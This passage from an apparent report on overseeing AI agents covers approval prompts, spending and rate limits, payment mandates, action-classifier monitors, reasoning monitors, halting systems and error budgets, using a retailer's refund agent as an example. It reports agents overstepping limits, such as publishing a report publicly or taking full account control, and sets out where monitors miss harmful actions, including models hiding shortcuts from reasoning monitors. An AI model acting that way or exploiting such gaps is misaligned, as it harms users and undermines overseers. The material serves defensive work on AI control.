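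Yan's results give some reason to doubt that asking less often would fix this. Another group first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, ask, or never allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action. Overall, they blocked only 39.6% of overreaching actions. The comparison shows that fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers, but it isn't a clean test of prompt frequency, because the designs differed in other ways and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment.

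Many users turn off approval prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 reports of file incidents in which the user had approved actions automatically.

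In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners said they gave up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust. A retailer that gave its agent more autonomy because clerks had approved the last thousand refunds might be relying on approvals that clerks gave without checking the refunds.

### From approving to interrupting

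Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more favourable account of what experienced users do. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

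That is plausible, but the figures don't show that users catch more harm this way. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions should rise when they stop approving each action. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. When Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, the most common was that the user supplied missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed.

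Interrupting also works better for code than for refunds. A coding task can last many minutes, and developers can test and review the result before they release it. A refund may go through in a second, before a clerk watching the screen can react.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on fatigue supports its argument against universal approval. The same evidence gives less support to the idea that monitoring is an adequate replacement.

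### Plans and irreversible actions

The case for keeping human approval is stronger where each decision covers a lot of work or where a mistake would be hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing people the plan before consequential work begins, and asking again when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. *The CASE Framework* similarly reserves advance approval for actions with serious consequences.

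An approver can see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve, which is often unclear from a single command. Suppose the retailer's agent is working on repeat complaints and proposes to refund up to $60 to every customer who received a late delivery from a particular carrier. Before any refunds are issued, a manager can ask whether the carrier should pay or whether a voucher would be enough. A ten-minute review of the plan could replace several hundred quick approvals of single refunds.

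Approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it. The agent might refund customers of another carrier, or discover halfway through that the delivery records are wrong. The retailer would need to check payments against the approved plan as they happen, and require a new approval if the plan changes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 participants in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Participants in an earlier part of the research had been dissatisfied with confirming everything at the end. These findings are evidence about efficiency more than safety.

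Irreversible actions are rare enough in many jobs for people to review them properly. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a person overseeing 2,000 actions a day would have 16 to approve, which would take 24 minutes at 90 seconds each. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of each action, and about half of the actions were in software engineering, where undoing a mistake is often easy.

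Refunds can be hard to reverse, because the retailer may never recover money it has paid to a fraudster. If it required approval for every action that is hard to reverse, clerks would again have to make 2,000 decisions a day. Instead, it would have to select claims by amount or by how doubtful they seem. Reviewing 100 unusual claims a day for five minutes each would take clerks just over eight hours in total, and they would have time to compare photographs or call the customer. The other 1,900 claims would then depend on other controls. Anthropic similarly wants an automated check to handle most commands in its own product, but advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

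### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations will have a legal duty to provide human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

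Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exemptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

The article does not apply yet. *The CASE Framework* gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly later. Those intended for public authorities,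 however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

An agent that handles ordinary retail refunds is probably not high-risk under these rules. One that does similar work in a welfare office could be, because the European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists systems that decide whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Having an official approve every decision would not change the agent's risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The office would also struggle to argue that the oversight was effective if the official had 12 seconds per case and saw only the agent's recommendation.

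## Limits on spending and volume

Limits on spending and volume set a maximum for a number, such as an amount of money or a count of calls. Software checks every request against the maximum, so nobody has to read the request. If clerks review only 100 of a retailer's 2,000 refund requests a day, the limits still apply to the 1,900 that the refund agent settles by itself. The checks can be fast, and Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for each one by the Open Agent Passport.

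### Computing costs and payments

An agent spends money on computing, mainly the language model's processing, which providers usually bill by the token (a short piece of text). It may also pay money out, as the refund agent does.

The amount an agent spends on computing has little to do with the amount it refunds. Suppose each refund request costs the retailer 10 cents in computing, or $200 a day, compared with $80,000 in refunds. An agent that accepts one false claim can lose $200 while using 10 cents of computing. An agent that retries a broken link to a carrier's records once a second, at 10 cents a try, would use $2,880 of computing in eight hours without refunding anybody. The retailer therefore needs a limit on refunds to restrict fraud and a separate limit on computing to stop the retries.

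The distinction is less clear when agents buy their own computing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes a service that lets agents pay for data, web content and the use of AI models, often a few cents at a time. A retailer that used it would have to decide which budget those purchases count against.

### Types of limit

| Limit | Possible setting for the refund agent | What could still happen |
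|---|---|---|
| Per action | $200 for one refund | Two refunds for the same order |
| Per task | $200 for everything paid on one complaint | False claims spread over many complaints |
| Per counterparty (whoever receives the money) | $300 a month to one customer | One fraudster with many accounts |
| Per period | $90,000 a day in total | Wrongful refunds that fit under the total |
| Rate | Five refunds a minute | Steady losses at a slower pace |
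| Expiry | Permission to pay ends after an hour | Wrongful refunds within the hour |

A per-action limit can be checked using only the details of one payment. Limits per task, customer or day also need a running total, so somebody has to build a record to provide it. The sample passport in Uchibeke's paper lists a daily cap of five times the maximum for one payment, but no rule in the sample refund policy uses it. Even with such a rule, an agent making maximum payments at the permitted 60 calls a minute could use up the day's allowance in five seconds.

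Rate limits slow this down. At five refunds a minute and $200 each, the retailer's agent would need 90 minutes to pay out $90,000, which gives staff some chance to notice. The same limit allows 7,200 refunds a day, so it would rarely delay ordinary work.

If each payee has a separate budget, adding a payee raises the total an agent can spend, even if no individual budget goes up. In its software for agents, the payments company Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee with its own budget.

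### The $90,000 daily cap

The $200 limit alone allows payments of up to $400,000 a day. A daily cap of $90,000 holds the retailer's worst daily loss to that amount and leaves $10,000 above an average day's refunds for ordinary variation.

The retailer could not replace the daily cap by lowering the limit on each refund. To keep 2,000 refunds within $90,000, it would have to set that limit at $45, and the agent could no longer refund an honest customer for a $180 coat.

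Now suppose the agent pays $80,000 in proper refunds and also makes 100 wrongful refunds of $40 each. The wrongful refunds add $4,000, bringing the total to $84,000, which is below the cap. If this happened every day, the retailer would lose $1.46 million a year.

A lower cap would not solve the problem. With a cap of $82,000, the agent would have to refuse the last 50 refunds of the day. If the wrongful requests were spread evenly among the others, about 48 of those 50 customers would be honest. A spending cap is not meant to detect fraud. To find the wrongful refunds, the retailer would have to check refunds for mistakes, perhaps with an error budget, which counts mistakes instead of money.

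Caps can also stop legitimate work. If a sale triples the number of requests to 6,000, the agent reaches the $90,000 cap after 2,250 average refunds, and the other 3,750 customers have to wait. A malicious group could use up the cap on a normal day with 450 false claims of $200 each. The retailer needs to decide beforehand who may raise the cap and whether clerks will take over when the agent stops.

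If the cap resets at midnight, the agent could pay $90,000 just before midnight and another $90,000 soon after. Applying the cap to the total paid in the previous 24 hours, recalculated at each payment, prevents this.

### Enforcement outside the model

Instructions to the model don't reliably limit a single refund, and they are even less reliable for enforcing a daily cap. If the retailer starts a new copy of the agent for each complaint, no copy has a record of what the others have paid.

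The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard from Google for purchases by agents. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Its spending limits therefore have to hold even if an attacker controls what the agent tries to buy.

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) puts limits in a gateway, a service that all of an agent's calls pass through. The agent cannot see or change these rules. One new type of rule adds up what an agent has spent in a session and refuses the next purchase once the budget is gone, even if that purchase is small enough to be allowed on its own. But a gateway cannot limit payments that bypass it, so the retailer also has to make sure the agent has no other way to pay.

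### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced version 0.2, which lets agents pay when no person is present.

AP2 covers purchases, not refunds. Suppose the customer with the torn coat wants a replacement, the retailer has none left, and a manager lets the agent buy one from a supplier for up to $200. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the agent to have mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what it may do. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps.

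The agent first drafts two open mandates, which contain conditions instead of final details. The checkout mandate describes what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate limits how it may pay. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows both to the manager. Once the manager has agreed and confirmed their identity, for instance with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs the mandates. The mandates name a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so a thief who copied them could not use them without that key.

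The manager can now leave. The agent puts together an order, and the supplier replies with a signed statement of the items and the price. The agent then writes closed mandates for that exact purchase and signs them with its key. They include a mathematical fingerprint of the supplier's statement, which prevents anyone from attaching the payment to a different order.

Next, the agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the purchase against the manager's limits before it releases a payment token. The supplier checks the order against the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks the token and takes the payment. AP2 requires ordinary code to do all these checks, even at a company that uses a language model to communicate with the agent.

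AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a mandate can contain, including a range for the amount, a list of payees, a range of dates, the number of times the agent may reuse the mandate and a total budget for all uses. The document's sample mandate would suit the retailer's manager because it has a $200 maximum, allows only one payee and expires after one hour. The agent uses it for a $199 purchase 13 seconds after the mandate is issued.

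The document also shows how easily a program could misread a limit. It defines the maximum amount in cents, so the sample mandate lists $200 as 20000. But a shorter example of the same field has 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend 100 times what the manager intended.

If a deceptive web page leads the agent to choose a badly made coat, the mandate caps the loss at $200. The supplier's signature proves what the supplier offered, but not that the coat is good.

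AgentCore payments, which AWS launched fully on 18 August (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026), has a simpler arrangement. A developer opens a payment session with an expiry time and, optionally, a budget. The example session in AWS's *Create a payment session* has a budget of $100 and lasts 60 minutes. When either runs out, the service refuses further payments. These limits apply to each session separately, so if the retailer opened 2,000 such sessions in a day, its agents could still spend $200,000.

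### When many agents spend at once

A cap can fail when several agents draw on it at the same time. Suppose $100 of the retailer's daily cap is left, and 20 copies of the agent each have a $100 refund to pay. If all 20 check the balance before the payment system records any payment, each finds $100 and pays. Together they spend $2,000, which is $1,900 over the cap. This is a design fault that engineers know how to fix, rather than harm that a working cap would still allow.

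The solution is to reserve money before paying it. The system that keeps the balance checks the amount and sets it aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt. It allows a payment only if:

spent + reserved + new payment ≤ cap

With $89,900 spent and nothing reserved, the first $100 request brings the total to exactly $90,000, so the system allows it and reserves the money. The second request would bring the total to $90,100, so the system refuses it and the other 18. The system moves the reserved $100 to spent when the first payment goes through, or releases it for another request if the payment fails.

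If the connection drops, the payment system may have paid the customer without the agent receiving confirmation. If the retailer then released the reservation, the agents could spend the same $100 twice. The retailer should check whether the payment went through before releasing it. It should also give each refund a unique reference, so that the payment system can recognise a retry and avoid paying the customer again.

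Reservations also work when nobody knows the exact price in advance, which is normal for computing. The retailer might reserve $2 for a long model call, pay the 70 cents it turns out to cost and release the other $1.30. AgentCore payments supports similar purchases, in which the agent agrees to a maximum and the seller charges for actual use.

Payment services handle competing requests in different ways. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, the service deducts a payment from the session's budget before signing it, and the payment does not count against the budget if signing fails. This is close to a reservation, although AWS does not explain there whether two simultaneous requests could both pass the budget check. Dakota subtracts scheduled payments as well as past ones when it calculates the remaining budget. Otherwise, a customer might not learn that a scheduled payment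 was over budget until the day it was due.

AP2 has a weaker defence. It forbids an agent from signing overlapping purchases under one mandate unless the agent has received a receipt showing that the earlier purchase was rejected. Credential providers and payment processors may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. AP2 therefore relies mainly on the agent's side to prevent them, even though it treats agents as potential attackers. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. This helps as long as the model cannot use the key in any other way.

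### Budgets for sub-agents

Reservations protect a shared budget, but they do not help if every new agent gets its own budget. Suppose the retailer gives an agent $1,000 to reduce repeat complaints, and the agent starts 10 sub-agents. If each sub-agent receives a new $1,000 budget, together they can spend $10,000. If each of them then starts 10 more with the same budget, those 100 agents can spend another $100,000.

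Sub-agents should therefore draw on their parent's budget. The parent could give each of the 10 a fixed share of $100, but then one might run out while others had plenty left. They could all reserve money from the same $1,000 instead, but a single faulty sub-agent might use it all. The retailer could also share the $1,000 but limit each sub-agent to $200 of it. A sub-agent's permission to spend should also expire no later than its parent's.

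AP2's current specification does not cover passing mandates from one agent to another, so firms that want this have to write their own rules. For computing, AWS's gateway can apply one limit to a user across every tool, model and agent behind it, so 10 agents started under the same identity share that limit.

### Runaway computing costs

AWS added rate limits to its gateway in August 2026, explaining that an agent calling a failing tool may keep trying all night. Companies can now limit how many requests a user makes, how many tokens a model processes for that user and how long connections stay open. AWS offers all three because each limit misses some costs. Retries produce many requests, a difficult problem may use many tokens in a few requests, and a long research session can hold a connection open while sending very little.

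AWS's limits apply per second and per minute, so they limit how fast costs grow but not the total. If the retailer allowed 30 calls a minute, the agent that retried every second would use $1,440 of computing in eight hours instead of $2,880. A total budget would stop it sooner. With $100 left in the budget and no rate limit, the agent would run out in about 17 minutes. Ordinary refund work would also stop if it drew on the same budget.

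Suppliers' warnings about runaway costs are easier to find than details of actual losses. AWS does not name a customer that suffered the overnight failure or give the size of a bill. In TechRadar's *Wanted*, an opinion article from August 2026, Sammy Zoghlami of the software company Nutanix warns of "bill shock" from unmanaged token use. He compares it to the early days of cloud computing, when employees ran up large bills on company credit cards, but gives no recent case either. He recommends a gateway that tracks token use across a company's models, much like the one AWS sells.

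Zoghlami also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by 2027 for reasons such as fears of cost overruns and inadequate risk management. The forecast suggests that managers worry about cost, but it does not show how often agents run out of control. The case for a computing budget rests more on how little it takes to set one up than on evidence about how often large losses occur.

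### Harm that costs almost nothing

Even perfect spending limits don't prevent harm that costs little to cause. If the refund agent had the necessary access, it could delete the retailer's entire order database with one command. It would use a fraction of a cent of computing and make no payments, so it would stay within every limit on money, tokens and calls.

The retailer could instead limit the number of records that the agent changes. A maximum of 50 an hour would stop the agent from deleting the whole database, but not from giving one customer's new address to an abusive former partner, because that changes no records.

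## Monitoring agents while they work

A monitor is a person, rule or model that watches an agent's actions and can raise an alarm or stop them. Monitors can detect harm that spending limits would miss. For example, a retailer's refund agent might look up the address of a customer unrelated to the complaint it is handling. The lookup costs almost nothing and changes no records, but a monitor could flag it as suspicious.

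### From a recorded action to a halt

Monitoring starts with a log, a record of what the agent did. For each refund, the retailer might record the order number, the amount, the account that received the money, the time and the evidence the agent looked at. A log alone cannot stop the agent, but staff can use it to work out what happened.

An alerting monitor reads the log while the agent works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Suppose five accounts with the same delivery address each claim a $180 refund for a torn coat in one week. Each claim is within the retailer's limits, and clerks who saw the claims on different days would probably not connect them. A monitor that compares refunds by address would connect them, but by the time it raises the alarm, the agent has paid out all $900.

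A blocking monitor makes the agent wait for a decision before each action. It could stop the last of five fraudulent $180 refunds, so the retailer would lose $720 instead of $900. It might also delay a refund to an honest customer who lives in a student house with four other people who bought coats.

Per-action authorisation also blocks actions before they take effect, but it usually checks a single action against fixed rules. Monitors can draw on more of the agent's history, and many use an AI model to judge cases that no rule covers. OpenAI describes a monitor for long tasks that reads everything the agent has done so far and looks for signs that it is getting round a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

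Organisations can easily mistake a monitor that only sends alerts for one that blocks. OpenAI monitors some of the requests that other companies' software sends to its models, and can send alerts to an address the company chooses. According to its documentation, setting up these alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. For some types of request, OpenAI sends alerts but never stops the conversation, and this system does not cover requests through its Chat Completions interface. Even when OpenAI does stop a request, the customer's own program still has to stop carrying out actions.

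### Anthropic's action classifier

The automated check that replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code is a blocking monitor, which Anthropic described in March 2026. Claude Code lets the agent do two kinds of things without this check. The agent can read and search files, because this changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project, because developers can review those edits later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow each one.

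The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text. Without the explanations and results, the classifier lacks some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

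This design relies on the user having the authority to approve actions. A developer usually has that authority over their own code, but a customer who writes to a refund agent cannot approve their own refund. A retailer that copied the design would have to give the classifier its refund policy and tell it to treat the customer's messages only as claims.

The classifier works in two stages. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower, more expensive second stage seldom runs.

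Anthropic measured the share of harmless actions that a check blocks (the false-positive rate) on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. It measured the share of harmful actions that a check lets through (the false-negative rate) on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised. It also generated 1,000 attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Generated data leaks missed |
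|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses in only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also found these actions only because an employee refused them or someone or something flagged them afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

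In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, if a manager told a retailer's agent to look after customers affected by a late lorry and the agent gave each of them $200, the monitor could wrongly treat the payments as authorised.

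Anthropic tried to fix the classifier's misses by rewriting its instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The harm from these misses therefore remains, and Anthropic accepted it in exchange for fewer interruptions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying until the classifier made a mistake. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because repeated attempts at the same thing are not independent.

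### Why most blocked actions are harmless

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. At Anthropic's error rates, the classifier would block about 8 of the harmful actions and let 2 through. It would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so about five in every six blocked actions would be harmless.

These proportions depend on how common harm is. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same classifier would catch 83 of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be correct. If only one action were harmful, nearly all of its blocks would be mistakes. Many false alarms therefore don't prove that a monitor is bad, because the agent may rarely do harm.

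A monitor can make good use of people's time even if it raises many false alarms. Someone who investigates 48 alarms, of which one in six is real, has a much better reason to concentrate than someone who answers 10,000 approval prompts, of which one in a thousand is harmful. However, the reviewer would never see the two harmful actions that the monitor missed.

The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and catch roughly nine harmful ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 810 wrongful blocks but lets about one more harmful action through. This is worthwhile for most coding work, where the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a wrongful block, but it would not be if the extra harmful action deleted the retailer's order database.

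At these rates, the first stage alone would wrongly block 170 of 2,000 honest refund requests, and the two stages together would wrongly block eight. The rates may not apply to refunds, though, because the classifier looks for actions that go beyond what a user allowed, while the main risk with the refund agent is that it makes a permitted payment because someone lied.

### Rules that a monitor does not know

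The classifier did much worse in an independent April 2026 test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because some were file edits that the classifier does not check.

A later experiment helps explain why ambiguous requests are so difficult. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents' automated checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions outside the permitted scope.

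In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The researchers' answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention this. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the action. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the experiment, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the tool results the agent had received.

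The high miss rates therefore largely measure how often a checker fails to guess unwritten rules. They still matter because real users also leave rules unwritten, and the colleague would still lose the files.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. This time the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Many of Codex's remaining misses came from how it rated risk. In one run it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

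With the rules stated, checkers also did better when they could see what the agent's tools had returned. In a comparison across several models, checkers that saw only the commands missed 60% of the wrongful job cancellations, while checkers that could also read the earlier tool results missed 4%. A cancellation command may contain a job number but not the owner's name, which appears only in those results. This is a disadvantage of hiding tool results, as Anthropic does. However, Anthropic's design is meant to protect checkers from hostile text, and the experiment put none in the material they read.

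The agents also behaved better with the rules stated. When all three repeated the 128 tasks, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Yang and colleagues had taken the rules from their own answer key, so they were complete and correct, but an organisation would have to write its own. The retailer might allow the agent to refund an order only once, within 30 days of delivery, and only to the card used to pay for it. These rules would help both the agent and its monitor, but neither could use them to determine whether the coat was torn.

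### Later evidence on Anthropic's classifier

By August 2026, Anthropic could cite three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, but it chose a role with full control of the account. In each case, Claude then found a safer approach or consulted the user.

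The actions have little in common except that each went far beyond the request. A spending limit would not have stopped any of them. Narrower access rights might have prevented the second and third, but they would have had to be in place before anyone knew what the agent's task required.

Besides running the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

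Two of Anthropic's other results are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did, and an AI model graded the harm. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded with the classifier. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks switched off, so the models already resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own.

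### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and some monitors read it. If the refund agent wrote that a claim looked false but that approving it would close the case faster, the retailer would have evidence of a problem that the payment record does not show.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model keeps writing down its actual reasons. If a developer penalises the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions an improper shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

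Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would then wrongly conclude that the model had improved. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing.

A retailer that buys access to a model usually does not control how the developer trained it, so the retailer cannot easily tell how far to trust the model's reasoning. Anthropic's classifier avoids this problem by ignoring the reasoning, but may therefore miss a harmful plan whose individual actions look innocent. Anthropic considers the classifier and reasoning monitoring complementary.

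### The time between an alarm and a halt

With an alerting monitor, the agent can keep acting while people or other software decide what to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this worked in August for models in training and testing. Small classifiers checked a model's internal activity as it produced each piece of text. They passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examined the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events.

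OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it paged the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the agent's work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Without this default, an uncertain team might let the agent continue while it investigated. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored.

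In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that did not lead to the expected halt.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains how the halt works. The monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. An agent has to call its model to choose each new step, and the software that runs the model checks at every call whether the job still has permission. If it doesn't, the software blocks the call. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten this delay. For serious risks, the monitor can pause the job without waiting for a person.

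An agent that takes ten actions a second could take 350 more during a 35-second shutdown. If an alert and a human decision each took 30 minutes, the agent could take 36,000 actions before anyone ordered the shutdown. A faster off-switch would then make little difference, because nearly all of the delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

The refund agent is much slower. It handles 2,000 requests a day, or one every 43 seconds, so if halting it took 35 seconds, about one more refund would go through. But in an hour it would handle 83 requests and could pay out up to $16,600. If a group of fraudsters sent claims as fast as the agent could pay them, a rate limit of five refunds a minute would limit the loss to $60,000 an hour. Rate limits therefore make monitors more useful, because slower payments give staff more time to respond to an alarm.

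If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all calls from the jobs it covers until Control Room recovers. Otherwise, anyone who disabled the monitor would also disable the halt. But this means a fault in one system can stop a lot of legitimate work. A retailer with a similar arrangement might send refund requests to clerks whenever its monitor failed, so honest customers would still receive their money, though more slowly.

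### Error budgets

An organisation can also use what it learns from monitoring to decide how much autonomy an agent should have. *The CASE Framework* proposes doing this with an error budget, an idea from the engineering of large online services. The organisation sets a target success rate, and the budget is the number of errors that this target allows:

error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

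If the retailer wants 99% of refund decisions to be correct, it can accept 20 errors in 2,000 daily decisions, or 600 over 30 days. While plenty of this error budget remains, the retailer can let the agent do more. If the agent made 540 errors in ten days, the retailer might lower the amount the agent can refund on its own from $200 to $50 and send larger claims to clerks. Once the budget ran out, the retailer would stop giving the agent more autonomy.

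This makes the decision depend less on a manager's impression that the agent is doing well. But *The CASE Framework* does not specify how much autonomy should change as the budget shrinks, so the retailer would have to decide that itself. A simple count of errors also treats them all alike, although revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner is far worse than refunding $10 too much. The retailer could keep a separate budget for serious errors, with a target close to zero.

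Errors also count against an error budget only if somebody finds them. A hundred wrongful refunds a day would fit under the retailer's daily spending cap but would be five times its daily error budget of 20. If the monitor detected only ten of them, the agent would appear to be well within its error budget. If the retailer relied on the monitor for its count, a worse monitor would lead it to give the agent more autonomy.

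The retailer would do better to check a random sample of refunds, including those that raised no alarm. At five minutes per refund, two clerks could check 100 a day in about four hours each. If about 5% of refunds were wrongful, they would find around five a day, provided they could tell wrongful refunds from proper ones. Over a month, this would give the retailer a fairly good estimate of the true rate of wrongful refunds.

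### How much evidence 300 cases provide

Before letting the agent settle refunds alone, the retailer might check 300 of its decisions and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

This chance is just under 5%, and it would be smaller at any higher error rate. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If it finds one error, it needs a sample of 473 to reach the same conclusion.

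Even an error rate just below 1% would produce almost 20 wrongful refunds a day, worth up to $4,000. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 cases without an error. For an error that happens once in 100,000 decisions but exposes the whole customer database, it would need about 300,000 cases, or five months of refunds. Testing alone can't establish that such a rare error won't happen, so the retailer also has to limit what the agent can access.

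The calculation assumes that someone has checked each case properly, so 300 approvals from tired clerks do not count. It also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the agent will handle later. Three hundred complaints about the same delayed lorry are closer to one test repeated 300 times. Fraudsters can also change their methods once they learn that a person no longer approves each refund, and the earlier error rate is then a poor guide to the new one.

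Changing the task similarly weakens the evidence. If the 300 refunds were all below $50, they show little about how the agent would handle a refund for a $180 coat, where customers have more reason to lie. They show even less about whether it can work for days on reducing repeat complaints, because that work does not divide neatly into separate cases and an early bad decision can affect everything that follows.

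A change of model is harder to notice because the agent may keep its name, tools and instructions. The new model may be better on average but still fail on cases the old one handled correctly. The retailer could give both models the same past complaints and examine the cases where their decisions differ. It could then go back to having people approve the agent's decisions until it has checked enough new ones.

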